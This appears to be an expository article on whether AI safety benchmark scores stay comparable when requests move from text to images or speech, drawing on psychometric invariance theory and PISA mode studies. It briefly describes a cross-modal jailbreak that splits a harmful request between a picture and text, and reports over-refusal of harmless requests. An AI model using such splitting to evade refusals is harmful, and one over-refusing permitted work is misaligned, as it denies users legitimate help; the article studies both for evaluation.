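# Whether safety benchmarks measure the same thing when moved to images, audio and other formats

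## What changes when a safety test is moved to another format

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of requests and a rule for judging the replies, which researchers use to compare how AI models respond to requests they should refuse. Early benchmarks consist of written text because language models accepted nothing else. Many models now also accept images, speech and video, and researchers often test them on such input by converting an existing written benchmark. A request's modality is the kind of input that carries it, whether text, image, audio, video or a mixture.

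Developers often publish the scores for different modalities next to each other. In an early example, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI converted its written safety tests to audio with a text-to-speech program and played them to GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound. The model scored 0.99 in text and 1.0 in audio on avoiding unsafe replies, and 0.89 in text and 0.91 in audio on avoiding needless refusals. OpenAI concluded that refusals had transferred well from text to speech. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) lists "text to text" and "image to text" safety in separate rows with the same description. It reports a change from the previous model of +0.10% for text to text and −0.33% for image to text.

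Converting a safety test to another format can change much more than the format, so scores on the original and converted versions do not always measure the same thing.

### From requests to a rate

A typical benchmark contains requests in categories such as fraud, hate speech or malware. Researchers send each request to the model, often as a standalone message, and a scorer turns each reply into a number. "Scorer" here means the judge, usually a second language model, together with its instructions, the scale, and the threshold at which a reply counts as unsafe or as a refusal. Researchers then average these numbers to get a rate.

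A benchmark's safety score depends heavily on the threshold for counting a reply as safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the scorer of AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. Its judge model gives 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous reply and 1 for a refusal, and the headline figure is the percentage of replies that score 1. An ambiguous reply therefore lowers the headline figure as much as a harmful one.

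Two rates are in common use. The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. The unsafe response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of responses that the scorer judges to give harmful help. The two rates need not add up to 100%. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna gave unsafe responses to 2.7% of direct requests and explicitly refused 46.0%, so at least half of its replies were neither unsafe nor explicit refusals. The refusal count came from a keyword search, which can miss indirect refusals.

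A model can reach a high refusal rate by over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, so a high rate is not necessarily good. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built from biological research prompts, Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of any model but barely distinguished the prompts it should have refused from those it should have answered.

### One request in three other forms

A seed item is a written request that serves as the original for other versions. A mild example is "Write a fake doctor's note that I can give to my employer."

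The simplest way to turn a written test prompt into an image is to show its text in black on a white background. The wording stays the same, but the model has to read it from a picture.

Replacing part of a question with a picture is a more drastic change. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used a language model to pick out each question's key phrase and an image generator to illustrate it, then reworded the question to refer to the picture. In the example, the key phrase is "fake doctor's note". The image would show a sheet of headed paper with a signature, and the typed part would become: "The image shows a type of document. Write one that I can give to my employer." That text is unobjectionable by itself, so the model has to identify the object and combine it with the text before it can judge the request. Liu and colleagues made this difficult on purpose and present the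 rewording as an attack.

For speech, a synthetic voice reads the seed sentence aloud word for word. The recording adds features that the text lacked, such as accent and pace. To keep these from varying, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same neutral American female voice for all the safety items in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*.

Drawn text and speech preserve the wording of a request, while picture substitution changes how it is put together. The labels in published tables can obscure this difference. For example, Liu and colleagues also made "typography" images, but these show only the key phrase as text and are paired with a reworded question, so the request is still split between the image and the question.

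Versions of a benchmark made from the same seed items in different modalities are parallel forms. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) made such versions from 972 seed items, and its checks give some idea of how faithful each conversion was. On the first attempt, text-recognition software recovered the exact source wording from 97.8% of the images of text, and speech-recognition software recovered it from 98.4% of the recordings. The test for generated pictures was looser. Two AI models judged whether each picture matched the source phrase, and both accepted only 80.6% of them. A second round of generation raised that to 96.4%, and human annotators settled the rest. The most common fault across pictures and videos was a missing object, and about a quarter of the failures involved abstract concepts that were depicted ambiguously.

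### Five sources of a score difference

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 test requests when they are written and 60 when the same requests are presented in another format. The gap could come from differences in the requests' content, the model's comprehension, its disposition to refuse, or the scorer, or from chance. Several of these are likely to contribute at once.

Abstract concepts such as "fake" can be lost when a request is converted to an image. A picture of a forged doctor's note looks like a picture of a genuine one, so the converted request may no longer involve forgery, in which case a model that answers it has done nothing wrong. Equations, code and text that relies on visual layout convert poorly to speech, and OpenAI avoided or rewrote such items. It also cautioned that mistakes in its audio results might come from the text-to-speech program and not from GPT-4o.

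A model may fail to understand a request even when it has been converted faithfully. It may misread the lettering or mishear a word, then answer a different request or none. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026), a study of requests spread over several images, compares two models with versions of them built for longer reasoning. The reasoning versions misunderstood fewer prompts and gave more unsafe responses, which suggests that the originals had looked safe partly because they misunderstood the prompts. This evidence is limited, since it comes from only two pairs of models and reasoning training changes more than comprehension. Some researchers nevertheless take the possibility seriously enough to add a comprehension check, a separate test of whether the model understood the request. Pan and colleagues asked each model a harmless question about what the input contained, and computed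 their rates only over the inputs it had understood.

Most readers take a safety score to measure a model's disposition to decline requests. Disposition changes with format when the model understands the same request in both formats but is less inclined to decline it in one of them. The gap between understanding and acting can be large. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), GPT-4o-Audio detected background speech in 57.5% of cases but acted on it in only 8.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that disposition might vary with format partly because the part of a model that links vision to language is typically trained on data without safety examples.

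The scorer can also create a gap between formats that the model's behaviour doesn't justify. Under the instructions in *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), a reply counts as safe if it addresses only the harmless surface of a request and ignores the harmful intent. Few models will miss the intent of a plain written sentence, but more may miss it when half of the request is in a picture. These instructions would then rate the picture version as safer, where a different scorer might record confusion. The judge model can also miss the intent. If it receives only the reply and the typed half of the doctor's-note request, it cannot detect that the note was supposed to be fake. Scoring speech can leave a further gap, because OpenAI scored only the words of GPT-4o's spoken replies, not the sound, in most tests.

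Chance affects scores because a model can answer the same request differently on different runs. In OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), one new voice model scored 0.82 on conversations about emotional reliance, down from its predecessor's 0.88. OpenAI notes that the drop was not statistically significant. If each model were tested on an independent set of 100 conversations, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05, so a drop of 0.06 could easily occur by chance.

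Chance variation in a model's answers can also bias a comparison when researchers choose test items by how the model has already behaved. Liu and colleagues discarded every question that GPT-4 answered precisely in text. Some of the remaining questions will have stayed in because GPT-4 happened to decline them on that run, and it would answer a few of them on a new run in any format, including text. If the new run uses images, the increase in answers looks like an effect of the images. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a test with the opposite bias. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, so those same models would probably do a little better on a second run even if nothing had changed.

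### Which differences count as artifacts

An artifact is a difference that comes from the measurement and is irrelevant to the claim, so the same difference can be an artifact for one claim and a finding for another.

A voice assistant might mishear a fair number of harmful requests and give useless replies to them. Those replies belong in the score if the claim is that people get less harmful help from the product by speaking than by typing. But they are not evidence that the assistant recognises harm in speech as well as it does in text, and better speech recognition in the next release might remove the apparent safety. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests assistants that see the world from the wearer's point of view, records both whether a model understood the harm and whether it refused. No open-source model in that study understood more than about half of the requests, so a refusal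 rate alone would have been a poor guide to what those models recognised.

Some products are cascaded systems, in which one program transcribes the speech and a text-only language model answers the transcript. Aloufi and colleagues point out that transcription errors can dominate the behaviour of such a system, making it hard to tell whether a risk arose in the transcription or in the language model's reasoning. This may not matter much to someone deciding whether to release the product, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether the language model needs more safety training.

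A change of content can be legitimate in the same way. Picture substitution can fairly show whether people can get round a model's refusals by splitting a request between picture and text, which is what Liu and colleagues set out to learn, but it is a poor test of whether images themselves make the model less safe, because the wording also changed. Scorer error and chance are harder to excuse, since hardly any claim about a model or product is meant to include their effects.

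### Construct validity

A test's construct is the attribute it aims to measure, such as a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about that attribute. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot directly check attributes such as personality.

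Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark was valid. Even an author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The review also excluded benchmarks that needed audio or video, so it doesn't show how converted speech and video tests would fare.

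Two of its recommendations apply directly to converting a test to another format. The first is to test separately any side skill that a task requires, such as reading an image or hearing a sentence, which a comprehension check can do. The second is that anyone who adapts an existing dataset should report how results on the new version compare with results on the original.

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, about 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure, and only 38% ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Although 89% use fixed data, scores often shift with the random seed, the phrasing of the prompt or the version of the judge. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat these percentages as indicative. They also object more generally that safety scores are proxies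 of proxies, because a set of prompts stands in for a kind of harm and a number stands in for the replies to those prompts. Converting a test to another format adds another proxy, because a picture or a recording then stands in for the prompt.

The original written test may not be a reliable reference point. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed about 400 written requests from the benchmark HarmBench and found strong evidence that they do not measure a single attribute. Even if a written test and its spoken version were both valid, their scores might be on different scales, like thermometers marked in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Comparing the raw scores also requires measurement invariance, which means that models that are equal on the attribute being measured have the same distribution of scores in either format.

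## The theory of when two scores can be compared

Psychologists developed the theory of measurement invariance to find out whether a test works equally well for different groups of people. The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh. In slightly different notation, it reads:

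F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

X is the set of scores on the test's items, g is the group, and θ (theta) is the attribute the test aims to measure. F is the probability distribution of the scores, and the vertical bar means "given". At any given θ, the scores have the same distribution in every group. θ is a latent trait, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and instead estimate it from the pattern of responses.

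In a safety test, the respondents are AI models and g is the modality. Let θ be a model's disposition to decline harmful requests in the format it is facing, so that θ can be lower for images than for text. Invariance allows scores to differ between formats only because θ does. Suppose a model is just as disposed to decline harmful requests in images as in text, but misreads a tenth of the images. Its scores differ even though its θ is the same in both formats, so the test is not invariant. Suppose another model reads every image correctly, but had all its refusal training in text and is less inclined to decline harmful requests in images. Its θ is lower for images, so its score should be lower too, and the test can still be invariant.

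The definition applies to one grouping at a time. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not when the researcher also divides each sex by age. "Image" is a similarly broad label. It covers both a request drawn as black text and a request whose key phrase has been replaced by a photograph. A benchmark could be invariant between typed and drawn text but not between typed text and photographs.

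Meredith's groups contain different people, whereas researchers usually give parallel forms to the same models. The theory also covers this case, since Wu, Li and Zumbo extend their recommendations on invariance to the same respondents at different times. But the statistics change because each model's scores are paired across formats. A model with extra training on forged documents will tend to refuse the doctor's-note request in every format, even if its general disposition to refuse is ordinary. Its errors, the parts of its scores that θ does not explain, then correlate between formats. An analyst who assumes the errors are independent will attribute that correlation to θ and overestimate how closely θ in text tracks θ in images.

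Pairing also affects precision. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 requests in text and 60 of the same 100 as images. If its refusals in the two formats were unrelated, the standard error of the 20-point gap would be about 6.3 points. If the 60 requests it refuses as images were all among the 80 it refuses in text, the standard error would be 4 points.

### Four levels of invariance

The factor model reduces the definition to a few numbers that researchers can compare between formats. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use it to discuss language models. For a single trait it is:

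Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢθ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on item i. The intercept αᵢ is the expected score when θ is 0, the loading λᵢ is how much the score rises for each unit of θ, and the residual εᵢ is everything else that affects the score, including chance. Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance by how many of these numbers are the same in both formats. Each level adds a condition to the one before it.

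| Level | What is the same in both formats | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait, and in which direction | The overall structure of the responses |
| Metric | Loadings | Differences between models, and the trait's relations with other quantities |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Residual variances | Observed scores, including how much they vary |

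If an item is rated for safety from 0 to 100 and its expected rating in text is 50 + 10θ, two models with θ = 1 and θ = 2 have expected ratings of 60 and 70. If the loading falls from 10 to 5 when the request becomes an image, the same models have expected ratings of 55 and 60. Metric invariance has failed because the loading changed, and the models look more alike although neither has changed.

If instead the loading stays at 10 and the intercept falls to 40, the models get 50 and 60. They are still 10 points apart, so ranking them on images alone gives the correct order. But the 10-point drop from text to images does not reflect a change in θ. This is a failure of scalar invariance, and it matters most for the claim that models are less safe in images than in text, since that claim compares averages. Hirschfeld and von Brachel explain that when the relation between the construct and the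 score is not stable, a difference in means can come from either the construct or that relation.

Intercepts can differ for ordinary reasons. In Meredith's example, 86 women and 71 men, aged about 53, took a set of cognitive tests. The sexes differed on a test of general information, which Meredith attributed to the men's higher level of education rather than to a difference in the broad abilities behind the tests. Intercepts on a safety benchmark might differ in the same way if a developer had trained a model on images of forged documents but not on images of weapons.

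Scalar invariance, which Meredith calls "strong factorial invariance", is enough for comparing averages. Strict invariance matters for decisions about individual respondents. Suppose a developer releases only models that score above 65, and a model's expected score is 60 in both formats. If the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 in text and 10 in images, the model has a 16% chance of scoring above 65 in text and a 31% chance in images. Meredith makes the same point about hiring, where equally qualified applicants would have unequal chances if one group's scores varied more. Meredith concludes that strict invariance is essential for people who use tests in practice, but that scientists can also learn something from lower levels of invariance.

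Most safety benchmarks record only whether a reply was safe, and a score that is always 0 or 1 cannot follow a straight line. Meredith solves this by assuming that each item has an unobserved continuous response, which produces a 1 whenever it crosses a threshold. Thresholds then replace intercepts in the comparison, because raising the threshold has the same effect as lowering the intercept by the same amount. In safety testing, the scorer sets part of the threshold. A judge that accepts a vague reply to a written request but requires an explicit refusal for a picture has a higher threshold for pictures.

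Pass-or-fail items also have to meet a stricter condition. Meredith states, without proof, that the relation between θ and the chance of passing is the same in every group only if the continuous responses behind the items are strictly invariant. This is because extra noise in the continuous response flattens that relation. Noise doesn't change the average of a 0–100 rating, but it can change a pass rate.

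### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory describes pass-or-fail items directly. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, tried both it and factor analysis on mood ratings from Minnesota and China, and treat them as two approaches to the same question. A common version, the two-parameter model, gives the probability that a respondent passes an item as:

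P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

In a safety test, "pass" means a safe response. The difficulty b is the level of θ at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely, so a difficult item is a request to which many models respond unsafely. The discrimination a is how sharply the chance of a safe response rises as θ passes b. The curve of P against θ is S-shaped.

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if models with the same θ have different chances of passing it in the two formats. Oshima and Morris describe a family of methods that measure DIF as the gap between an item's two curves. DIF is uniform if only the difficulty differs. One curve is then a shifted copy of the other, and the same format is harder for every model. DIF is non-uniform if the discrimination differs. The curves then cross, so the format that is harder for some models is easier for others.

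Uniform DIF is the simpler case. A model with θ = 1 responds safely to an item with a = 1 and b = 0 with probability σ(1), or 0.73. If converting the request to an image raises the item's difficulty to 1, the probability falls to σ(0), or 0.50. It also falls to 0.50 if the difficulty stays at 0 and the model's θ drops to 0. The pass rate is the same in both situations, although the model's disposition to refuse weakens only in the second.

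A shift that is uniform on the θ scale can change pass rates by very different amounts. When the difficulty rises by 1, the pass rate of a model with θ = 4 falls from 0.98 to 0.95, a drop of 3 points, compared with 23 for the model with θ = 1. Conversion has made the item harder by the same amount for both, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the stronger model copes better with images. A shift is hard to detect in scores close to the maximum, such as GPT-4o's in OpenAI's text and audio tests.

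Non-uniform DIF can mislead in a different way, by moving models' scores in opposite directions. If b stays at 0 but a falls from 1 to 0.5 when the request becomes an image, the pass rate of a model with θ = 2 drops from 0.88 to 0.73, while that of a model with θ = −2 rises from 0.12 to 0.27, so the less safe model appears to have improved. The result would be much the same if the continuous response behind the item were twice as noisy in images, because noise pulls every model's pass rate towards 50%. A comparison of formats would therefore make images look safer if it tested only the weaker model, and more dangerous if it tested only the stronger one.

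### Why item scores alone cannot settle the question

If every item's difficulty shifts by the same amount, benchmark results cannot distinguish a harder test from less safe models. The two-parameter model depends on θ and b only through the difference θ − b, so adding 1 to every difficulty has exactly the same effect on the pass rates as subtracting 1 from every model's θ. Collecting more requests or testing more models does not reduce this ambiguity, because it does not come from sampling error.

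The factor model has the same gap. If the conversion changes each intercept in proportion to the item's loading, the expected scores are the same as if the average of θ had shifted.

*A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2014) deals mainly with the Rasch model, a simpler item response model in which all items have the same discrimination. Because the zero point of the model's scale is arbitrary, observations can determine the difference in difficulty between two items but not the difficulty of either item alone. Bechger and Maris therefore define differential item functioning (DIF) as a property of pairs of items. A pair shows DIF if the difference between the two difficulties changes from one group to the other.

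When a safety test is converted, an analysis for DIF can therefore miss a shift that all the requests share, because it detects only conversions that affect some requests more than others. Suppose a faulty rendering program draws all the requests in a small, blurred font and makes each one harder by 1. The distances between items stay the same, so an item-by-item analysis finds no DIF. Every model's estimated θ falls by 1, and the researcher reports a safety gap that the analysis seems to support. The analysis would give the same result if the font were clear and the models really were less disposed to refuse what they read in images.

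Because the zero point is arbitrary, analysts usually put the two sets of scores on one scale using anchor items, which they assume behave the same in both formats. The choice of anchors can change the conclusion about whether a model has become less safe. For example, three requests, about fraud, malware and weapons, might each have a = 1 and b = 0 in text, with a model passing each 73% of the time. When the requests are given as images, its pass rate stays at 73% for fraud but falls to 50% for the other two. If the fraud request is the anchor, the model is as safe as before and the other two requests have become harder. If the other two are the anchors, the model's θ has fallen by 1 and the fraud request has become easier. Both interpretations predict the observed pass rates exactly.

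Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, work through a similar invented case about arithmetic tests in primary and secondary school. With one choice of anchor, half of the secondary pupils reach the pass mark, and with another, about 10% do, although both analyses fit the answers equally well. They also analyse real data from 12-year-olds who took a set of 15 figure puzzles, 424 on a computer and 572 on paper. The puzzles looked the same in both versions, but their relative difficulties differed clearly between the two (p < 0.0001). The puzzles seemed to form three clusters, and relative difficulties held steady within each cluster, so there was more than one possible anchor. Different children took each version, so the presentation may not be the only cause of the difference.

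Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, note that anchors are usually chosen by statistical tests or rules of thumb, and suggest a criterion based on the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. A common assumption is that only a minority of items have DIF, so the largest group of items that agree with each other is the natural anchor. That may be reasonable for a school test with a few badly worded questions. It is much less reasonable for a benchmark whose items have all gone through the same text-to-speech program or image generator, because any fault in the program is likely to affect most of the items in the same direction.

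Giving both forms to the same models does not solve the problem either. If a person takes two versions of a vocabulary test in one afternoon, we can safely assume that their vocabulary has not changed, so a lower score on the second version suggests that it is harder. The corresponding assumption for a model would be that its disposition to refuse is the same in images as in text, which is what the comparison is meant to test.

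The remaining evidence comes from outside the item scores. Human readers can check whether the converted requests still mean the same thing, comprehension checks can test whether the models understood them, and people who are not told which format each reply came from can rescore a sample of the replies. If these checks find few problems, a drop in refusals shared by all the requests is more likely to reflect a weaker disposition to refuse. How much more likely depends on what the checks cover. For example, a model that can answer a harmless question about a picture can see what is in it, but may still have missed what the user wanted to do with it.

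### Equal and unequal averages

Similar scores in two formats are not reliable evidence that a test carried over well, nor are different scores reliable evidence of a problem, although developers and researchers tend to treat them that way. In the non-uniform example above, the models with θ = 2 and θ = −2 pass 88% and 12% of the time in text, and 73% and 27% in images. Their average is 50% in both formats, even though the item works differently in images for both models. Two failures can also cancel out. If models are less disposed to refuse spoken requests and the scorer is more lenient with replies to them, the pass rates for text and speech may be almost identical.

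Sühr and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in personality research. People's average scores on one standard questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Such questionnaires contain reversed items, so agreeing with "I am outgoing" raises the extraversion score and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A program that gives the top answer to every question gets 5 on the ordinary items and 1 on the reversed ones. If there are equal numbers of each, its average is 3, which is within the human range. Sühr and colleagues conclude that similar averages are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that two groups share a trait.

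A test can be invariant and still produce unequal averages. A thermometer that shows 15 degrees in one room and 20 in the next may be accurate in both. Similarly, a model whose refusal rate is 20 points lower with images may be less safe with images, in which case an invariant test would have to show the difference.

A more sophisticated check is whether scores in the two formats predict an outside result equally well, such as how often the models give harmful help in real use. This check also fails, for a reason that Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, takes from a 1997 paper by the psychologist Roger Millsap. Suppose the average θ is 1 in text and 0 in images, and a fifth of the variation in the scores is noise. The best estimate of a model's θ is then its score moved a fifth of the way toward the average for that format. A model that scores 1 has an estimated θ of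 1.0 in text and 0.8 in images. A perfectly invariant test therefore gives different predictions from the same score, and identical predictions would be a sign that the test is not invariant. Borsboom complains that psychologists kept treating equal prediction as proof of an unbiased test long after Millsap's paper.

### Personality tests for language models

AI researchers have used measurement invariance most directly to criticise giving human personality tests to language models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

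The first experiment compared the models' answers to a 50-item questionnaire with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. Sühr and colleagues measured agree bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. They scored all the items in the direction of the trait, then subtracted the average for reversed items from the average for ordinary ones. People's agree bias averages close to 0. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. GPT-4's agree bias was higher than 89% of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

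The second experiment tested whether the models' answers had the same structure as people's. The 60-item questionnaire is designed so that human answers fall into five groups of items, one for each of five personality traits. Sühr and colleagues collected 100 completed questionnaires from each model in each of three settings. In two settings the model played a series of characters, and in the third the researchers fixed its first answer in advance. No model's answers fell into the five groups in any setting. This is a failure at the configural level, so there is no basis for comparing a model's average extraversion with a person's.

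A hundred questionnaires is a small sample for finding structure among 60 items, so some of the disorder may be noise. The variation also came largely from the characters in the researchers' prompts, because the models' answers varied too little to analyse without them. The three models are also several generations old. But the agree-bias result does not depend on the characters, and it is enough to show that the average scores of at least two of the models meant something different from a person's.

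Sühr and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that reading human traits into such scores is a basic error, since psychologists calibrate each test on a particular human population. They want tests designed for AI instead. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) are more optimistic about borrowing from psychology. In *Machine Psychometrics*, they propose measuring stable tendencies in AI systems, such as suggestibility, without assuming that the systems have human psychology. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because both hold that a human-like score does not establish a human-like trait.

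Safety benchmarks avoid part of this criticism because researchers wrote them for models. The statistical requirement still applies when a benchmark moves to another format, and it is hard to meet in practice, as the personality study found. Loadings describe how scores vary across respondents, so estimating them requires many varied respondents. It is unclear whether a language model counts as one respondent or as a population of characters. If it counts as one, a study that compares the text and image scores of three models has three respondents, far too few to test even metric invariance.

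### Two views of validity

Invariance concerns the relation between a trait and a score, so it presupposes that the trait exists. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validation should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how the scores correlate with other variables.

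To test a converted benchmark under the causal view, researchers could strengthen a model's disposition to refuse, for instance by further training, and see whether its scores rise in both formats. If only the text score rose, either the image test does not measure that disposition or the training did not carry over to images. Even if both scores rose, they might not be comparable, because the disposition could affect them by different amounts.

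The main alternative is the argument-based view in Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). In this view, researchers validate the claims people make from test scores, rather than the test itself, and more ambitious claims need more evidence. Researchers set out each step from the responses to the claim, identify the assumptions behind each step and look for evidence on the doubtful ones.

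The two views lead to different conclusions about the voice assistant that mishears harmful requests. On the causal view, its refusal scores are a poor measure of disposition, because mishearing also causes them to vary. On Kane's view, the scores may still support a claim about how much harmful help the product gives. That claim requires an accurate scorer and a realistic set of requests, but it doesn't assume a latent trait and so doesn't require invariance. A claim about the assistant's caution requires both a latent trait and invariance.

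Kane's approach is more useful for deciding which comparisons depend on invariance, and the causal approach for deciding what would count as evidence of invariance. The causal approach also requires the attribute to exist, a drawback that Kane's avoids. The analysis of HarmBench by Stewart and colleagues suggests that a general tendency to decline harmful requests may not be a single attribute. If a model's willingness to help with fraud and its willingness to help with weapons are separate attributes, there is no single θ to compare across formats, and each attribute needs its own comparison.

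Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a latent trait estimated from differences between individuals can cause those differences, but does not necessarily act as a cause within any one individual. A trait that explains why some models refuse more than others therefore need not correspond to anything that changes inside a single model when a request arrives as a picture instead of text. Showing that it does requires evidence about how that model processes the two formats.

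### Whether invariance is too strict

One objection to these conditions is that no real test meets them. With hundreds of items, some loadings and intercepts will always differ a little between formats, and a large enough study will find the differences statistically significant. Meredith concedes much of this, calling all the forms of invariance idealisations whose truth "can never be finally established in practice". If researchers applied the standard literally, they could hardly compare any two scores, even those of two groups of people on an ordinary exam.

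The usual reply is partial invariance, in which the analyst holds parameters equal across formats for the items that behave alike and lets the other items' parameters differ. The comparison of θ then depends on the items that behave alike. Reise and colleagues treat full or partial invariance as the way to establish a common scale, and many methodologists accept partial invariance as sufficient for comparing groups.

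Suppose a benchmark has 20 requests, each with a pass rate of 73% in text. Five of them involve abstract ideas that pictures convey badly, and their pass rate falls to 50% as images, while the other 15 do not change. The overall pass rate drops from 73% to 67%. An analysis that lets the difficulty of those five requests differ between text and images would find no change in θ and attribute the whole drop to the conversion. This corrects only the estimate of θ, so anyone comparing the published pass rates would still see a safety gap of 6 points.

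Partial invariance works well when a conversion damages only some requests. It does not help with a shift that affects every request, because the analyst still has to know that the 15 items are sound and cannot learn this from the scores. The data in the example would also fit if θ had fallen by 1 and the 15 items had become easier by 1. Most people would find that explanation less plausible, probably rightly, but they would be relying on what they know about pictures, not on the statistics.

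Another way to relax the standard is to estimate the largest effect an artifact could have and compare it with the gap between scores. For example, speech-recognition software failed to recover the exact wording of only 1.6% of Pan and colleagues' recordings, so garbled wording could change a refusal rate by at most 1.6 points. A 20-point gap between text and speech would need another explanation, such as the models' disposition, how well they recognize speech, or the scorer. The effects of speech recognition and scoring each need a separate limit before the rest of the gap counts as a difference in safety.

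## What mode experiments on people have shown

Schools and survey organisations often change how they deliver questions, such as from paper to computer or from an interviewer to a web form. A mode effect is a change in responses caused by the delivery method. Experiments on people have an advantage over comparisons of AI models because the attribute being measured usually does not change with the format.

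### PISA's move from paper to computer

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. In 2015, the OECD moved most countries from paper to computer. It wanted the new scores to be comparable with earlier ones and with those of countries that still use paper. *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* (2016) describes the randomised field trial it ran to test whether they would be.

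Each country that was switching to computers aimed to test 1,950 students from 25 to 30 schools. Software randomly assigned students within each school to one of three groups. About 23% took a paper test of questions from earlier PISA rounds, 33% answered the same questions on a computer, and the rest took new questions that were not part of the comparison. Each of the 18 paper booklets had a matching computer version. Fewer than 2% of the questions had technical faults on the computer, and the OECD left these out of the analysis.

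Randomly assigning people to take a test on paper or on a computer makes it possible to distinguish a harder test from weaker respondents, which item scores alone cannot do. The two groups should have the same average ability, apart from chance, so if the computer group scores lower, the questions are harder on a computer. This works even if every question has become harder by the same amount.

The OECD checked the assignment by comparing the groups' backgrounds. Gender and school grade each differed significantly between the groups in only one of 57 national or language samples, but reported internet use and smartphone use each differed in 20. The OECD suspects that the computer test influenced these answers, because students filled in the questionnaire after working on a computer for two hours. If so, the mode also affected the questions used to check whether the groups were alike.

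The difficulty of the questions on paper and on computer correlated at 0.94, and the OECD concluded that the two modes measure the same constructs. The correlation shows that the questions kept nearly the same order of difficulty, but it is weaker evidence than that conclusion needs, because it would stay the same if every question became harder by the same amount. For example, three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on paper and 0, 1 and 2 on computer have a correlation of exactly 1.

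The OECD then fitted three statistical models of the mode effect. In the notation of the two-parameter model, the chance that a student answers question i correctly on a computer is:

| Model | Chance of a correct answer on a computer |
|---|---|
| Constant shift | σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ) − δ) |
| Item-specific shift | σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ) − δᵢ) |
| Second trait | σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ) − cᵢφ) |

Here δ (delta) is the extra difficulty on a computer. In the second-trait model, φ (phi) is a trait that varies among students, such as how much trouble they have with computers, and cᵢ is how strongly question i depends on that trait.

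The constant-shift model fitted worst. The second-trait model fitted best on every criterion, including those that penalise complexity. The OECD nevertheless chose the item-specific model, because it fitted only slightly worse than the second-trait model and students' scores under the two correlated at 0.999. That choice assumes that a computer makes a given question harder by the same amount for every student in every country.

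Most of the item-specific effects made questions harder on a computer, some made them easier, and many were not statistically significant. The OECD treated the questions without a significant effect as strongly invariant and used them as anchors to link the computer scores to earlier rounds. There were 61 anchors in science, 51 in mathematics and 65 in reading. The OECD let the difficulty of the other questions differ on a computer. This is a form of partial invariance in which an experiment supports the choice of anchors.

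This method can miss a real mode effect that is too small to be statistically significant on a single question. Suppose 3,000 students answer a question in each mode, and 51% get it right on paper and 49% on a computer. That difference is not statistically significant, so the question qualifies as an anchor. But if all 60 anchors have a drop of that size, the average score also drops by 2 percentage points, and the analysis treats this as a loss of ability. Researchers therefore need to test the anchors' combined effect as well as each anchor separately.

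### What the adjustment left uncorrected

The education researcher John Jerrim and his colleagues ran such a check on the field-trial data from Germany, Ireland and Sweden. They compared about 1,400 students who took the questions on paper with about 2,000 who took them on a computer. The computer groups scored 0.10 to 0.20 standard deviations lower in mathematics and 0.15 to 0.20 lower in reading. The gap in science was 0.25 in Germany but only 0.07 in Sweden. A gap of 0.2 equals about 20 points on the PISA scale.

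Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the questions were harder on a computer, and scores dropped substantially, even though the percentages of correct answers in the two modes correlated at about 0.95.

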